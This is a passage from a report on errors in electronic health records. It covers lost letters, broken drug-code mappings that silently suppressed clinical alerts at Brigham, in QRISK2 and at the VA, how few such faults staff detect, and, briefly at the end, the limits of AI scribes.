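The figure of 24,000 probably overstates the number of missing letters. Newcastle Hospitals' *Patient related documentation* explains that the total includes internal documents, and some of the letters may have been duplicates or mistakes. The hospital group also pointed out that the total was less than 0.3 percent of its patient contacts. The share of all letters that should have gone out would be more informative than that comparison, which makes the problem look small.

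The letters at Newcastle Hospitals were waiting for a signature that nobody had given. The hospitals had used Cerner's software since 2009, according to UKAuthority's *Regulator criticises use of digital systems at Newcastle Hospitals trust*, although the BBC blamed a new computer system. The signing requirement held back letters that may have been accurate, whereas with copied notes, false statements went through because clinicians signed text they had not checked.

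A larger backlog in Nottingham had a similar cause. In 2017, hospitals there found that they had never sent 411,000 digital documents, according to Whittaker's *Review concludes response to patient letters failure 'was appropriate'*. About 22,000 were high-risk letters to GPs that had stayed in the system because nobody had marked them as authorized. The hospitals investigated and found no significant harm, but the case became public only years later, when BBC News published *Nottingham University Hospitals Trust failed to send 400,000 letters*.

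Hospitals in Leicester failed to send 14,443 discharge letters between March 2023 and March 2024. According to Pulse's *GPs asked to report patient harm*, the hospitals audited 120 randomly selected patient records and asked GPs to get in touch if they were concerned that a missing letter had harmed a patient. GPs are badly placed to recognise such harm. Commenting on the Newcastle case, George Rae, a GP who chairs a regional doctors' council, said that without the letter a GP would be "absolutely unaware" that the hospital had changed a patient's medication.

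## Changed identifiers and broken mappings between systems

Software can also misinterpret data that arrives on time and in full, unlike the lost orders and unsent letters. Programs exchange and act on codes that no clinician reads, so these errors can last for years.

### How a rule depends on someone else's codes

Many EHRs show the clinician an alert when a patient's record meets certain conditions. Suppose Mrs. Keller's clinic wants a yearly kidney test for everyone who takes metformin, a common diabetes drug. A programmer writes a rule that shows a reminder if the medication list contains drug 215 and there is no kidney test from the past year. The rule identifies metformin only by the number 215, which is defined in the drug dictionary, a separate table that other people maintain.

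Later, those people give metformin a new number, 8031. Doctors notice no difference, because the screen still shows the drug's name. But the rule still checks for 215, so it shows nothing for a new patient on metformin, just as it would for a patient who doesn't take the drug. Every entry in the new patient's record is correct, but the rule no longer covers everyone it was written for.

If the dictionary's staff then reused 215 for a hay fever drug, kidney reminders would start appearing for people with hay fever, and somebody would probably complain. The missing reminders would be much easier to overlook.

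### The thyroid alert that stopped

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happened at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted patients on it to have a thyroid test every year. An alert suggested the test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

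In November 2009, amiodarone's internal number changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old number in their records, so their alerts still worked, and new patients weren't due for an alert until they had taken it for a year. After that, alerts slowly declined as patients with the old number stopped taking amiodarone and others started it under the new number.

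Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the hospital's software for a comparison of EHRs. He meant to use the thyroid alert as an example of what the system could do, but it failed to appear for several test patients. Those patients presumably had the new number, since the alert still worked for the old one. With older test records, he might not have noticed the fault. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after the number changed.

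To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quieter weekends. They estimated that the system should have produced 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but it produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29 percent. This meant roughly 20 alerts a day instead of 28, a difference no individual doctor was likely to notice.

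The shortfall does not show how many patients missed a test, because the same alert could appear several times for one patient and some doctors would have ordered the test without a reminder. The researchers did not report whether anyone's thyroid disease went undetected as a result.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

After this discovery, Wright's team plotted how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had fired over the years and looked for odd patterns. The graphs showed three more faults.

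| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's number changed | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | The rule acquired two stray conditions | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
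| Aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. In 2009 the lead-test alert for two-year-olds stopped working, while the alerts for children aged one, three and four continued. Someone had added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status to the rule but left the values blank. The software treated blank conditions as false, so no child could qualify. Wright and colleagues suspect that an employee meant to edit a different rule.

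Staff were supposed to record every rule change in a separate database, but it listed none for this rule since 2006, and the software's automatic log was faulty. The team therefore had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after the change. In 2011 somebody had removed the stray conditions, again without a note, so it is unclear whether that person had noticed the missing alerts.

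The other two faults were easy to notice. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. Many users reported the problem immediately.

The heart alert depended on an outside service that sorted drugs into classes. After a server restart, the service began reporting that the class that includes aspirin was empty. The alert's rule was correct, but it now suggested these drugs for patients who were already taking them. Users complained almost immediately, but technicians took weeks to find the cause.

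### Other hospitals

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who responded, 27 (93 percent) had seen at least one such malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen said changes to codes or data fields had contributed. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

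The 93 percent is not a reliable estimate for American hospitals as a whole, because the researchers sent the questionnaire to a professional mailing list and people who had struggled with broken alerts were probably more likely to answer. On the other hand, respondents could report only the faults they knew about. The survey is good evidence that the Brigham was not unusual, but it cannot show how common silent faults are.

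Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organizations and EHR products, including problems after code set updates. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or through the skin. A common cause was a list that wrongly included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body.

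Such a list can cause both false alerts and missed ones. A warning meant for patients on steroid tablets could appear for someone using a steroid skin cream. A reminder to prescribe a beta blocker after a heart attack could fail to appear because the patient uses beta-blocker eye drops for glaucoma.

### A heart-risk calculator with the wrong inputs

A broken mapping can also produce a wrong number that looks reasonable. QRISK2 is a British calculator that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. GPs use it to help decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The software company TPP built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices, where the calculator could fill in a patient's details from the record.

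QRISK2 used one set of medical codes, Read 2, and SystmOne used another, CTV3. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were already missing from QRISK2 before it was integrated, and that errors in mapping between the two sets made the problem worse. Suppose a patient has a disease that raises the risk of a heart attack, but the mapping leaves out its code. The calculator treats the patient as free of the disease and gives a risk of 9 percent instead of 11. Since 2014 the threshold for offering a statin has been 10 percent, so the doctor may not offer one, and the score itself would not look wrong.

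TPP identified the errors in April 2016, but scores dating back to 2009 may have been wrong, according to Geddes's *In full*, NHS England's letter to GP practices. Scores were unaffected if the doctor had cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, which bypassed the faulty mapping, or had used the calculator's online version. A doctor who tried both the pre-filled form and typed details for an affected patient could have seen two different scores, but few would have had a reason to do both.

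The widely quoted figure of up to 270,000 patients is imprecise. It corresponds to about 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices, and Geddes writes that an average practice might need to review "up to around 100". TPP's reports selected patients for review by comparing their original score with a new one based on their latest data. Some scores had risen only because the patient was older. Other scores may have been wrong without crossing a treatment threshold, which would have kept those patients off the priority lists. The number of patients who ever had a wrong score could therefore be higher or lower than the quoted figure.

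The harm was probably small for most of these patients. Tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was relatively small, and MHRA (2016), the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, called the overall risk low. The error mattered most for patients whose scores it moved across a threshold. Neither the regulator nor NHS England counted heart attacks that a correct score might have prevented.

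Fixing the mapping also couldn't recover every correct score. Some patients were taking statins because of an old score above 10 percent, but their new scores were below that. The statin had lowered their cholesterol, which is one of the calculator's inputs, so the new score did not show what their risk would be without treatment. Geddes's letter advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose whether to stay on the drug or try going without it.

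### The wrong drug numbers at Veterans Affairs

The VA's new EHR, the one with the unknown queue, also had to exchange drug information with the old system that most VA hospitals still used. Every drug has a VA-wide identifying number. When a doctor prescribes a drug in the new system, the system sends that number to a shared database. If the patient later visits a hospital with the old system, the software there retrieves the number and uses it to check any new prescription for dangerous interactions, duplicates and allergies.

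From October 2020, the VA's new health record system sent wrong identification numbers for some drugs to a database that other hospitals relied on. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traces the fault to a coding error by Oracle Health, formerly Cerner. The error affected prescriptions that the VA's mail-order pharmacy handled together with at least one other prescription, and it gave different drugs the same number when their records were sent to the database. The new system's own records were correct, and patients received the right drugs in the mail.

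A false alarm exposed the error. On March 31, 2023, a clinician at a hospital with the old system prescribed a drug and got a warning that it interacted with one the patient was already taking. Staff knew the two drugs did not interact and reported the warning. Specialists found the cause the same day, nearly two and a half years after the first wrong numbers went out.

The same fault could also hide a real danger. If a veteran takes a blood thinner but the database has the number for an antacid, the old system will check new prescriptions against the antacid. A doctor who then prescribes a drug that causes bleeding when taken with the blood thinner will get no warning and will have no reason to report anything.

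Oracle Health corrected the software on April 7, 2023, but this fixed only new prescriptions. The wrong numbers for about 120,000 patients remained in the database. About 67,000 of these patients had also received care and prescriptions at hospitals with the old system, and the VA did not know whether any had been harmed.

The VA asked Oracle Health to resend correct data but withdrew the request in November 2023. VA prescriptions are valid for at most a year, so the agency decided to let the wrong entries expire instead. But it marked old prescriptions as inactive only after 485 days, so the last of the wrong entries was due to become inactive in August 2024, sixteen months after a software repair that had taken one week.

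In the meantime, the VA told clinicians at all 166 medical centers with the old system to check drug interactions by hand for patients who had been treated at a site with the new one. Many veterans take 10 to 20 drugs, so checking by hand is a lot of work. The VA monitored whether each hospital had acknowledged the safety notice, which is much easier to find out than whether clinicians did the checks. The inspectors eventually accepted that the VA had dealt with the problem, and VA OIG lists the recommendation on correcting the data as closed in February 2025.

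While tracing the wrong numbers, the VA found other faults in the same connection. Some prescriptions and allergies were missing from the database, and some drugs that doctors had stopped still appeared as active. Because the VA could not tell whose data were affected, it classified about 250,000 patients as at risk.

One patient could not make enough cortisol, a vital hormone, because of a brain injury and depended on daily prednisone to replace it. When the patient entered a residential treatment program in spring 2023, the latest prednisone prescription was missing from the data the pharmacist saw, so nobody there prescribed the drug. By the fifth day the patient felt faint and was behaving strangely. Staff called an ambulance after the patient found the prescription on a cell phone.

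A nurse practitioner admitting this patient had also received a false interaction warning and had overridden it because the patient was already taking the drugs. This is a normal response to a warning that seems wrong. But the whole problem was discovered on March 31 because staff asked why a similar false warning had appeared.

The inspectors also found a gap in the original testing. The test plan covered whether data got from the new system to the shared database, but Case told Congress in 2024 that nobody had verified that the data were accurate when users of the old system retrieved them. A wrong drug number would pass such a test if it reached the database.

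According to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, the VA installed the new system at 13 more medical centers in 2026 and plans 26 more in 2027, so the old and new systems will have to exchange data for some time.

### Passing a test without the ability it measures

Testing can also fail because the tested codes are too few and known in advance. In 2017 the American EHR vendor eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle a False Claims Act case. Its software needed federal certification for doctors to receive incentive payments for using it, and certification required the software to look up standard drug codes. The Justice Department alleged that the company had typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program instead of enabling it to retrieve any code from the full database.

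For those 16 drugs, the tester would see the same results as from a working system. Testing another drug, chosen on the spot, could have exposed the difference. The case began with a whistleblower, a software technician who had worked for New York City. The settlement did not establish liability. The alleged conduct was deliberate, unlike the faults at the Brigham and the VA, but in all of these cases the software appeared to work unless someone tried the right example.

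### Why missing alerts go unreported

Users at the Brigham reported the two faults that produced extra alerts within days of their onset. Wright and colleagues mention no user reports of the two that suppressed alerts, although both lasted more than two years. The VA's wrong drug numbers could cause false warnings and suppress real ones, and the error that staff noticed was a false warning.

An unwanted alert interrupts the doctor, who can see that it makes no sense when, for example, it recommends a mammogram for a baby boy. When an alert is missing, the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who needs nothing, so the doctor would notice only by remembering the test that the alert was meant to remind them about.

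Entries that disappear can go unnoticed for the same reason. At the VA's Columbus site, nurses clicked a button labeled "complete" after reviewing a patient's drugs, thinking it closed the review. The button instead made the drug order inactive, and the software did not notify the prescriber. Nurses canceled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way.

Four faults at one hospital are too few to measure how strong this pattern is. But hospitals depend heavily on users to report malfunctions, and users are the people least able to notice missing alerts. In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers said that user reports had revealed malfunctions, while only 6 had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. Even complaints about extra alerts do not always reach the people responsible for the alerts. Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions that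 the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### What counting alerts can find

A hospital can look for missing alerts by counting how often each one fires. The usual tool is a control chart, which plots the count over time against an upper and a lower limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that these limits should keep false alarms rare without taking too long to detect a real change.

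Suppose an alert normally fires between 70 and 130 times a day, with an average of 100. If a faulty edit switches it off, the count falls to zero and the chart shows the problem the next day. If the daily count instead drops by two each month, as patients with a new drug number gradually replace those with the old one, it takes 15 months to reach the lower limit of 70. The count may never reach the limit if the hospital keeps recalculating it from recent data. The thyroid alert had an extra year's delay before its count began to fall.

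In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined 226 alerts over five years, using statistical limits and experts who looked at the graphs. They found 21 suspicious changes in 8,300 alert-months (one alert followed for one month), or about one in every 400. That is few enough for staff to investigate, though a suspicious change is not necessarily a fault. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes an earlier comparison in which all six statistical methods tested found the known malfunctions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown malfunctions the methods would miss.

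The number of times an alert fires can also change when the software is working as designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection, fired much more often in April 2023. Technicians found no error in its logic. The increase came around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

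The Mayo team looked for alerts that clinicians often dismissed, starting with those that fired most. This is a sensible way to reduce needless interruptions, but it would not find an alert that had stopped firing, because clinicians could not dismiss it and it would rank last by frequency.

Counting is least useful for a fault that was there from the start. A control chart needs a baseline period of normal behavior, and the VA's connection had sent wrong drug numbers since its first day. False warnings could also replace real ones and leave the total unchanged. To find such a fault, somebody has to trace an example with a known answer from one system to the other. For instance, a tester could prescribe a blood thinner to a test patient in the new system and check which drug the old system lists.

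## Which errors were caught, by whom, and how late

At the Brigham, nobody noticed for more than three years that thyroid alerts were missing, while users complained at once about mammogram reminders for a baby boy. The delays in the other cases vary just as widely. In the table below, "unknown" marks information missing from the published accounts.

| Error | Who first noticed | What they had in view | Delay | What stayed unfound |
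|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-room examinations that observers could not confirm | Researchers | The visit itself | Unknown outside the study | Unknown |
| A wife's operations in her husband's record | A physician new to the practice | The record, and the patient's sex | Several years | Unknown |
| "PE" copied as a lung clot | The patient | His own memory | Nearly a decade | Unknown |
| Copied "moves all extremities" | Nurses | The patient's legs | None, but the second MRI came five days later | Whether doctors had examined him |
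| Wrong Medicare payment groups, 1985 | Government reviewers | The chart | Over a year | False statements in the chart |
| Inflated pneumonia codes, 1989–1996 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Which codes were false |
| Orders lost in Spokane's unknown queue | Patients and a radiology technician | Scans they were expecting | Four days | The full extent of the harm |
| Requests in the military's unknown queue | Auditors | The queue and patients' charts | Unknown | How long patients waited |
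| Orders for the wrong patient | The clinician who placed the order | The screen, and whom they had meant | Under ten minutes | Errors noticed later or never |
| Newcastle's unsent letters | Hospital staff | Unknown | Up to five years | Harm to patients |
| Thyroid alert that stopped | A researcher, by chance | Test patients who should have triggered it | Over three years | Patients who missed a test |
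| Lead-test alert that stopped | Unknown; researchers traced it later | A graph of alert counts | Unknown; it lasted 850 days | Children who missed a test |
| Floods of needless reminders | Users | The reminder and the patient | Almost none | Unknown |
| Heart-risk scores with wrong inputs | The software company | Unknown | Up to seven years | Heart attacks a correct score might have prevented |
| Wrong drug numbers at the VA | A clinician | A false interaction warning | Nearly two and a half years | Whether anyone was harmed |

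The table makes detection look better than it is, because it can include only errors that somebody eventually found. The last column is the weakest because investigators could usually say how long a fault had lasted, but seldom how it had affected patients.

One part of an organization may also miss what another has found. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the VA's health service told senior leaders in late 2021 that the unknown queue had harmed patients. In April 2022, the head of the VA's record program told Congress that they did not believe there was "any evidence that it has harmed any patients".

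### Additions and absences

At the Brigham, users reported the extra alerts within days, but apparently nobody reported the missing ones. In Oregon, Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four of the 21 suspicious changes on their graphs as malfunctions, dismissed eight and could not classify the other nine.

Three of the four malfunctions suppressed an alert. An alert about a blood thinner went from firing 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than 10 after a routine update to a drug list. Staff forgot to switch a flu vaccine reminder back on for two winters. A reminder to record the height of cancer patients, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped because the software no longer listed the clinic's department as active.

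An alert about drugs for heart patients normally appeared about 200 times a month, and the fourth malfunction at least doubled that. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. This one added only about seven alerts a day across a whole hospital, whereas the Brigham's faulty aspirin reminder added more than 3,600 a day. Extra alerts seem to draw complaints only when they are frequent or absurd.

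False additions to notes can last even longer, because they don't interrupt anyone's work. The hysterectomy in the man's record was conspicuous, but it stayed there for years until somebody read the page.

Patients in Spokane asked about missing scans within days because their doctors had told them to expect one. But a GP in Newcastle who did not know a patient had been to the hospital had no reason to ask for a letter.

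Patients also report wrong information more often than missing information. In a national Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, 51 percent of mental health patients said they had found an error in their record and 35 percent an omission. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients had noticed errors, and most of the 79 described wrong information.

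Omissions may look rare partly because a reader needs a second source to see them. In the intensive care study by Grattan and colleagues, a reviewer compared copied notes with orders and test results, and 61 percent of the errors were omissions. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, so records may still contain more wrong statements than omissions.

### Errors that cost a payer money

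Payers routinely search for errors, as Medicare does with its yearly samples and recovery audits. By contrast, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), a survey of patients, describes systems for checking the accuracy of clinical notes as "almost nonexistent".

The table fits this contrast. The wrong payment groups are the only errors in it that anyone other than researchers is known to have looked for without a prior complaint, accident or warning from elsewhere. The military's auditors, for example, searched their queue because the VA had already found problems in its own.

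Even among coding errors, the search favors those that change a payment. The error rates in the two Medicare studies exclude coding changes that did not affect payment.

Even reviewers looking for payment errors have tended to find them late. A payer can still recover its money after a year or more, but correcting the wrong code by then is too late for a patient whose next doctor has already relied on it.

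### Contradictions and falsehoods

Many of the discoveries began with a contradiction. The physician saw a hysterectomy in a man's history, and the VA clinician got a warning about two drugs that staff knew did not interact. Both could notice the error without knowing what had happened at an earlier visit, because the record conflicted with something any clinician would know.

The examinations documented in the emergency notes did not conflict with anything else in the records, so only people who had watched the visits could show that many of those examinations lacked support.

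Some people in the table found errors without a contradiction in the record, but each had a form of source evidence, because they knew something from outside the record. The man with "PE" in his history remembered that he had never had a lung clot. Wright knew which drugs the test patients were taking and which alert should appear. A clinician who cancels an order for the wrong patient knows whom the order was for.

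*Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit for nurses. Staff at Australian hospitals said nurses often struggled to detect errors caused by the software because they had to infer the doctor's intention from what the system had recorded. If a doctor picks a wrong but plausible dose from a menu, the order looks normal to the nurse.

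### Patients who read their own notes

Patients can compare a note with their memory of the visit, which coders and auditors cannot do. In 2017 Bell's team surveyed patients at three American health systems that had been sharing notes with patients for up to seven years. Of the 136,815 people invited, 29,656 (21.7 percent) responded, and 22,889 of those had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes.

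Among these readers, 4,830 (21.1 percent) had found something they considered a mistake, not counting misspellings. Another 13 percent were unsure. Of those who had found a mistake, 42.3 percent called the worst one serious, including 9.9 percent who called it very serious. About one in eleven of all these readers had found a mistake they considered serious.

The 21 percent is a share of patients, not notes. The question covered any mistake they had ever found, so patients who had read more notes had more chances to find one. Among those who had read one note in the past year, 10 percent reported a mistake, compared with 27 percent of those who had read four or more.

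At two of the health systems, patients could describe the mistake. The researchers classified 356 descriptions of very serious ones:

| Subject of the mistake | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 98 | 27.5% |
| Medical history | 85 | 23.9% |
| Medications or allergies | 50 | 14.0% |
| Tests, procedures or results | 30 | 8.4% |
| Physical examination | 24 | 6.7% |
| Something recorded as said or done that the patient says never happened | 24 | 6.7% |
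| Another patient's information | 23 | 6.5% |
| Left and right confused | 12 | 3.4% |

Some descriptions fit more than one category, and the table leaves out several categories, including social history (24 patients) and the care plan (15). One doctor had recorded a discussion of an injection's risks that, according to the patient, never took place. Another patient, who worked in health care, complained of "exams not done in the exam room".

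Only 24 of the 356 patients mentioned the physical examination, and some of those complaints concerned other problems, such as a wrong body mass index. This seems low, since Berdahl's observers could not confirm that residents had examined nearly half of the body systems they recorded examining. Clinic notes may be more accurate than emergency notes. Patients may also not consider a false "throat normal" very serious, or may not realize that the line means the throat was examined.

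Nobody knows what share of errors patients find. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 26 of 210 patients had identified errors, but privacy rules kept the researchers from learning how many errors the records contained.

Differences by education suggest that many patients miss errors. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 26 percent of readers with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12 percent of those who had not studied beyond high school. For serious mistakes, a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, health and the number of notes read. Less educated patients probably overlook more errors or are less willing to call something a mistake, since doctors are unlikely to make twice as many errors in the notes of highly educated patients.

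Bell's team did not check the reported mistakes against the records, and some may be disagreements between patient and doctor. People who had found a mistake may also have been more willing to answer the survey. However, some reports describe errors with obvious consequences. One patient noticed that a pathology summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes, but the detailed report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the correction changed the treatment.

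Other patients found a mistake but had trouble getting it fixed. One wrote that they had "repeatedly attempted to fix this" without success, and another needed months. In the Swedish survey, about 42 percent of patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it.

Patients may be better at catching errors when they can check an object instead of a text. *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals* examined reports about drugs that machines had packed into bags, one for each dose. Community pharmacies reported 227 incidents, of which patients or relatives discovered 54 and pharmacists discovered 28. The reports did not show who discovered another 119. Patients and relatives discovered half of the 108 incidents for which this was known.

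### What staff report and what they leave out

Hospitals rely mainly on their staff to find faults in the software. Kinlay's team interviewed 25 people at three Sydney hospitals, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and members of the teams maintaining the record system. The interviewees said that front-line clinicians find most errors, with pharmacists noticing them when they review prescriptions and nurses when they check a drug before giving it. One pharmacist on a maintenance team said, "you don't have anything that can alert you", and depended on clinicians to report problems.

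A dedicated office at the VA investigates such reports. *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns* (Meeks, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes the process. A clinician usually tells the local computer staff, who decide whether to pass the problem on. National analysts then question the person who noticed it, read the software's logs and try to reproduce the fault with a test patient. An investigation takes about 30 days on average.

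Meeks's team studied 100 completed investigations, drawn from 344 reports. Unsafe technology was the main problem in 74 and unsafe use of it in 25. In 17 cases, one part of the system depended on another without users knowing. For example, doctors ordered drugs for an admitted patient who was waiting in an outpatient unit. When the patient moved to a regular ward, the software removed some of those drugs from the active list because they were classed as outpatient orders.

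These investigations explain reported faults well but give little indication of how common such faults are. The 344 reports came from an organization with more than 1,700 sites of care, and Meeks and colleagues cite estimates that reporting captures fewer than 10 percent of medical errors in general. Only one of the 100 investigations concerned a failure to monitor the system for safety problems, perhaps because staff have no incident to report when nobody carries out a check.

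*The safety of electronic prescribing* (Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) audited 629 Australian hospital admissions and found 493 prescribing errors that the electronic systems had helped to cause. Only 66 of these (13.4 percent) showed any sign that somebody had detected them before the audit. The same systems prevented nearly three times as many errors as they caused, so the result does not justify returning to paper.

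*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) audited the records of 7,785 patients at two children's hospitals and compared the errors it found with the hospitals' incident reports.

| Errors found by the researchers | Total | Detected by staff | Formally reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical prescribing errors | 11,302 | Unknown | 36 (0.3%) |
| Potentially serious prescribing errors | 2,224 | 580 (26.1%) | 25 (1.1%) |
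| Prescribing errors that harmed a child | 40 | 7 (17.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Errors in giving drugs, seen by observers | 2,883 | Unknown | 0 |

The table shows that staff detected about a quarter of the potentially serious prescribing errors, and that there were about 4 reports for every 100 errors detected. Better reporting alone would still leave most of the serious errors unknown, because staff never detected them. None of the errors in giving drugs led to a report, although 144 of them harmed a child.

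These are among the few real figures for the share of errors that hospital staff catch, but they cover medication errors, not false notes. The researchers also identified the prescribing errors from records, so they would have missed a plausible order that the doctor had not intended. Counting such orders would lower the share that staff caught.

A recent Swiss survey seems to show much better reporting. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) asked physicians about incidents in the previous four weeks in which they thought the record system had put a patient at risk. Of the 1,933 who completed the survey, 398 had experienced one. The paper reports this as 23.9 percent, but 398 is 20.6 percent of 1,933, so some physicians presumably skipped the question. About half of the incidents were reported to a formal reporting system or to computer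 staff, and 17.6 percent of the physicians had told nobody.

The results differ from those at the children's hospitals largely because the two teams counted different things. Li's team started from errors that researchers had found, most of which staff had never noticed. The Swiss physicians could describe only errors they had noticed and still remembered. Fewer than one in ten invited physicians completed the survey, and those with a strong interest in safety may have been more likely to respond.

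The Swiss physicians also reported some kinds of fault more often than others. They formally reported 70.5 percent of crashes and other reliability failures, but only 36.9 percent of incidents in which somebody had the wrong patient's record, and 29.7 percent of confusing screens and similar design problems. A hospital that ranks its problems by the number of formal reports will therefore overestimate how common crashes are relative to patient mix-ups.

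Some physicians wrote that their reports had brought no response, and one described "a culture of silence" about the record system. Kinlay's team also lists fear of blame among the likely reasons for not reporting. A rise in reports can therefore mean that a hospital has become more open rather than more dangerous. Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* reports that research at two Australian hospitals found no relationship between the number of reported incidents and the actual rate of medication errors.

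### Estimating what two reviewers missed

As with the fish in a lake, the overlap between two reviewers' lists allows a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60 percent. If she is equally good at finding all the other errors, her 30 are 60 percent of the total, which must be 50:

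40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the reviewers have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error. If the records also contain 50 invented examinations that neither reviewer can detect, the formula still estimates a total of 50 errors, but 54 remain unfound instead of 4.

The same problem arises when every error can be found but some are much harder to find than others. Imagine 50 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80 percent, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 10 percent. Each reviewer then lists 50 errors, and about 33 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 76, which would mean both reviewers missed about 9, but the true total is 150 and they missed 83. Easy errors make up nearly all of the overlap, so the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

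The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work. If one concentrates on drugs and the other on diagnoses, few errors appear on both lists. But when two people read the same record for the same purpose, the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

The same caution applies when researchers use one method to test another. Kassakian's team had an expert look for suspicious changes on graphs of alert counts, and reported that control charts of the same counts detected 18 of the 19 changes to which they could be applied, or 95 percent. An alert that had been wrong since its first day could look normal both to the expert and on the control chart, and missing it would not lower that percentage.

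### Why several checks may catch little more than one

Hospitals often respond to errors by adding another check. If three independent checks each catch half of all errors, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

Now suppose that 30 percent of errors are invisible to all three checks, but each check still catches half of the total when used alone. It must then catch 50 of every 70 visible errors, or about 71 percent, and miss 29 percent. Three checks together miss 29 percent of 29 percent of 29 percent of the visible errors, which is about 2 percent of them, and all of the invisible ones. That comes to about 32 percent of all errors. For 1,000 errors, the two cases look like this:

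| Errors remaining | Every error is visible | 300 errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| After one check | 500 | 500 |
| After two | 250 | 357 |
| After three | 125 | 316 |
| After four | 63 | 305 |

The two columns differ only when the checks are combined. Each check alone catches half of the errors in both columns, so a hospital that tested the checks separately would see no difference.

Checks that are actually carried out can still miss the same error, as when a pharmacist and two shifts of nurses all relied on the same schedule for the late antibiotic. People can also check less carefully when each assumes that someone else has been careful.

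A single check may catch fewer than half of all errors. At the children's hospitals, the staff who handled the orders detected 26 percent of serious prescribing errors between them. Three independent checks would reach that figure if each caught only about 10 percent. If the checks tended to catch the same errors, each could have caught considerably more than 10 percent. The published totals do not show how much the checks overlapped.

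In the example with 300 invisible errors, a fourth check of the same kind would find only about 12 of the 316 that remain. A check that used source evidence and caught half of the invisible errors would find 150, even if it missed all 16 of the visible ones.

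## Errors in notes written by language models, compared with the older ones

An AI scribe works from a recording of the visit, a kind of source evidence that most of the older checks lacked. Its drafts still contain false entries, including some that templates used to produce.

### How a scribe writes a note

Suppose Mrs. Keller's doctor uses an AI scribe at her next visit. A phone on the desk records the conversation, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then condenses the transcript into the sections of a note template, such as history, examination and plan. Some scribes also fetch information about the patient from the EHR first. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a product called Suki does this. The doctor gets a draft to correct and sign.

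An AI scribe works only from sound, so it misses a lump that a doctor feels in a patient's abdomen but doesn't mention aloud. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that scribes systematically underrepresent such findings.

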